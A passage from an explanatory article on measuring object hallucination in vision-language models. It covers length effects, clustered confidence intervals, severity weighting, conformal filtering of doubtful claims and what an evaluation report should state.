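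Chen and colleagues found that later words were more likely to be hallucinated in every model they tested. This may be because models name the obvious things first, but *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) suggests that the deeper cause is the context that builds up, rather than length itself. Conversations that Li and colleagues ran in 2026 fit this explanation. When models could refer to their earlier answers, the share of hallucinated objects per turn rose from about 26 per cent to between 30 and 32 per cent. Without that history, it stayed between 21 and 25 per cent after the opening turns.

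Dividing the number of errors by the length of the text doesn't fully solve the problem. In the same study, people marked the errors in InternVL3-8B's brief captions and in its longer conversations with a simpler examiner. The conversations had more errors each (2.20 compared with 1.44) but far fewer per 1,000 characters (0.69 compared with 2.23). A reader who will act on every statement should care more about the number of errors in each text.

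A fairer comparison matches caption lengths. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) limits captions to 64 tokens in one test and 512 in another. A limit doesn't guarantee equal lengths, because a model can stop early. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reports a method that reduced hallucination but also cut the average caption from 61.1 to 29.6 words and recall from 0.78 to 0.70. With both the original and modified models limited to 64 tokens, the share of captions with a hallucinated object still fell from 28.0 to 21.5 per cent. But the modified model's captions were still shorter, so the paper lists full length matching as a missing control.

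Han and colleagues compared their models at several fractions of the maximum length. One model they trained hallucinated less at 80 per cent than the original did at 40 per cent, with comparable coverage. An evaluator can similarly cut every answer after its first claim, then its second, and so on, and calculate precision and coverage at each cut. Comparing two models at equal coverage then shows which one makes fewer errors. The evaluator should still report the results for complete answers, because those are what people read.

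### How uncertain is the score?

Claims about the same image often go wrong together. A blurred photograph can cause several errors, and Rohrbach and colleagues observed that one hallucination can lead to another, such as a "dog" followed by a "frisbee". Ten claims about one image therefore carry less information than ten claims about ten different images.

A standard formula from survey statistics, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to evaluations of language models, estimates the effect:

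design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of claims per image, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on claims about the same image. Suppose an evaluator checks 10 claims about each of 100 images and finds that 90 per cent are right. Treating the 1,000 claims as independent gives a 95 per cent interval from 88.1 to 91.9. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and the interval widens by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.67, to between 86.9 and 93.1. The 1,000 claims then give about as much precision as 357 independent ones.

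This kind of correction can have a larger effect. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as reporting that it more than tripled some standard errors.

The evaluator can get an interval without knowing ρ by having a computer draw 100 images at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score from all the claims about the drawn images. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the scores gives the interval. To compare two models, the evaluator should use each draw for both models and record the difference between their scores. If the models answered several times about each image, all the answers about an image stay together in the draw.

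Hsu and colleagues resampled by image in this way, using 2,000 images per model. They estimated that the share of asserted objects that were absent was 6.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (interval 5.7 to 7.5) and 7.0 per cent for InternVL3-8B (interval 6.2 to 7.8). These results don't justify ranking one model above the other. With few images, even a careful interval can be too narrow. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as a usual minimum for standard errors that allow for clustering, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points.

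These intervals account only for chance variation in which images the evaluator chose. If a model judge gave the verdicts, the score needs a separate correction for the judge's error rates.

### Weighting errors by severity

Miscounting people at a bus stop rarely matters, but miscounting tablets in a photograph of a pill box could, so a score can weight errors by severity. Alqahtani and colleagues give each minor error 1 point, each moderate error 2 and each major error 3, then average these points over an answer's errors to get its severity.

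That average would make a poor final score because adding minor errors can make an answer look better. An answer with one major error gets 3, but one with the same major error and four minor ones gets 7 ÷ 5, or 1.4. This matters less for Alqahtani and colleagues, who use the number to adjust how strongly training favours a corrected answer over a faulty one. A better score divides the total points by the number of claims that can be checked against the image. If both answers have ten such claims, they get 0.3 and 0.7.

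The weights are still a matter of judgement. Alqahtani and colleagues say that their scale isn't a calibrated measure of real-world risk, and there is no evidence that one major error does as much harm as three minor ones. The evaluator should define the levels for the intended use before judging starts, and report the number of errors at each level so that readers can apply their own weights.

The results also show why severity can't replace coverage. After training, the share of AMBER answers with a hallucinated object fell from 35.9 per cent to between 25.1 and 26.9, but coverage also fell, from 51.7 per cent to between 49.6 and 50.4. The versions that used severity did not clearly beat ordinary training.

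### Removing doubtful claims

A developer can also raise precision by deleting claims that are likely to be false. Conformal filtering does this with a statistical guarantee, and the IntroConformal method by Atabuzzaman and colleagues is a recent example. It sets the threshold for deletion as follows:

1. A model describes 400 images. Other software splits the descriptions into claims, and each claim gets a label of true or false.
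2. The model then answers whether each of its own claims is true of the image. Its confidence is p_yes ÷ (p_yes + p_no), where the two terms are the probabilities of answering "yes" and "no".
3. For every possible threshold, a program deletes the claims below it and finds the share of false claims among those left in each answer. It averages these shares over the 400 answers, counting an empty answer as zero.
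4. The program adds a margin for chance, √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n), and picks the lowest threshold at which the total is no more than 10 per cent. With n = 400 answers and δ = 0.1, the margin is 5.4 points, so the measured average must be 4.6 per cent or less.

For LLaVA-1.5 on COCO images, the threshold was 0.940. Because the program tries up to 20,000 thresholds, one might pass by luck, so the guarantee is looser than the target. With at least 90 per cent probability, the false share averaged over answers on new images will be no more than 17.0 per cent, though a particular answer could still be entirely false.

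On 100 test images, the average share of false claims per answer was only 5.4 per cent. But the filter had emptied 25 per cent of the answers, and those counted as free of error. Excluding them raises the average to 7.2 per cent. The correction is much larger for the method's predecessor, ConfLVLM, which *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced. In the same test, its average was 10.2 per cent with 57 per cent of the answers empty, which implies an average of about 24 per cent for the remaining answers.

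The filter also deletes many true claims. It deleted 97.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's false claims, but 59 per cent of the claims it deleted were true. The ConfLVLM paper's figures for random deletion imply that about a third of LLaVA-1.5's claims on this benchmark were false. If so, IntroConformal deleted roughly three quarters of all the claims and two thirds of the true ones. In one description of a pizza, it deleted a correct mention of a wine glass because the model's confidence was 0.927. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer and more accurate model, the filter left no answer empty, but 88 per cent of the claims it deleted were true.

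The guarantee assumes that new images resemble the 400 used to set the threshold and that the model hasn't changed since. It also depends on the labels, which GPT-4o produced for this benchmark. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 5 per cent of the labels at random, the filter became stricter and left 53.5 per cent of the answers empty, up from 25 per cent. The researchers accept that labels that are consistently wrong in one direction are more dangerous. For example, if GPT-4o often approved wrong counts, the threshold could be too low and the guarantee would not show this.

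An evaluator who scores a filtered model should report its precision and coverage before and after filtering, along with the share of empty answers.

### What a report should state

Someone who reads only "90 per cent accurate" can't tell which of these choices produced the number. A useful report states:

- the exact version of each image that the model received, including its size and any detail setting
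- the rule for splitting answers into claims, including what happens to hedges and duplicates, and the average number of claims per answer
- the reference for each kind of claim, and who made it
- the verifier, including the model version and prompt if it is a model judge, and its correct and incorrect rejection rates on a sample of these claims
- the number of undecidable claims, and whether they count as errors
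- precision and coverage, the length of the answers, and whether the score pools claims or averages over answers
- the result of the no-image test with the same prompt
- the number of images, and intervals from resampling those images
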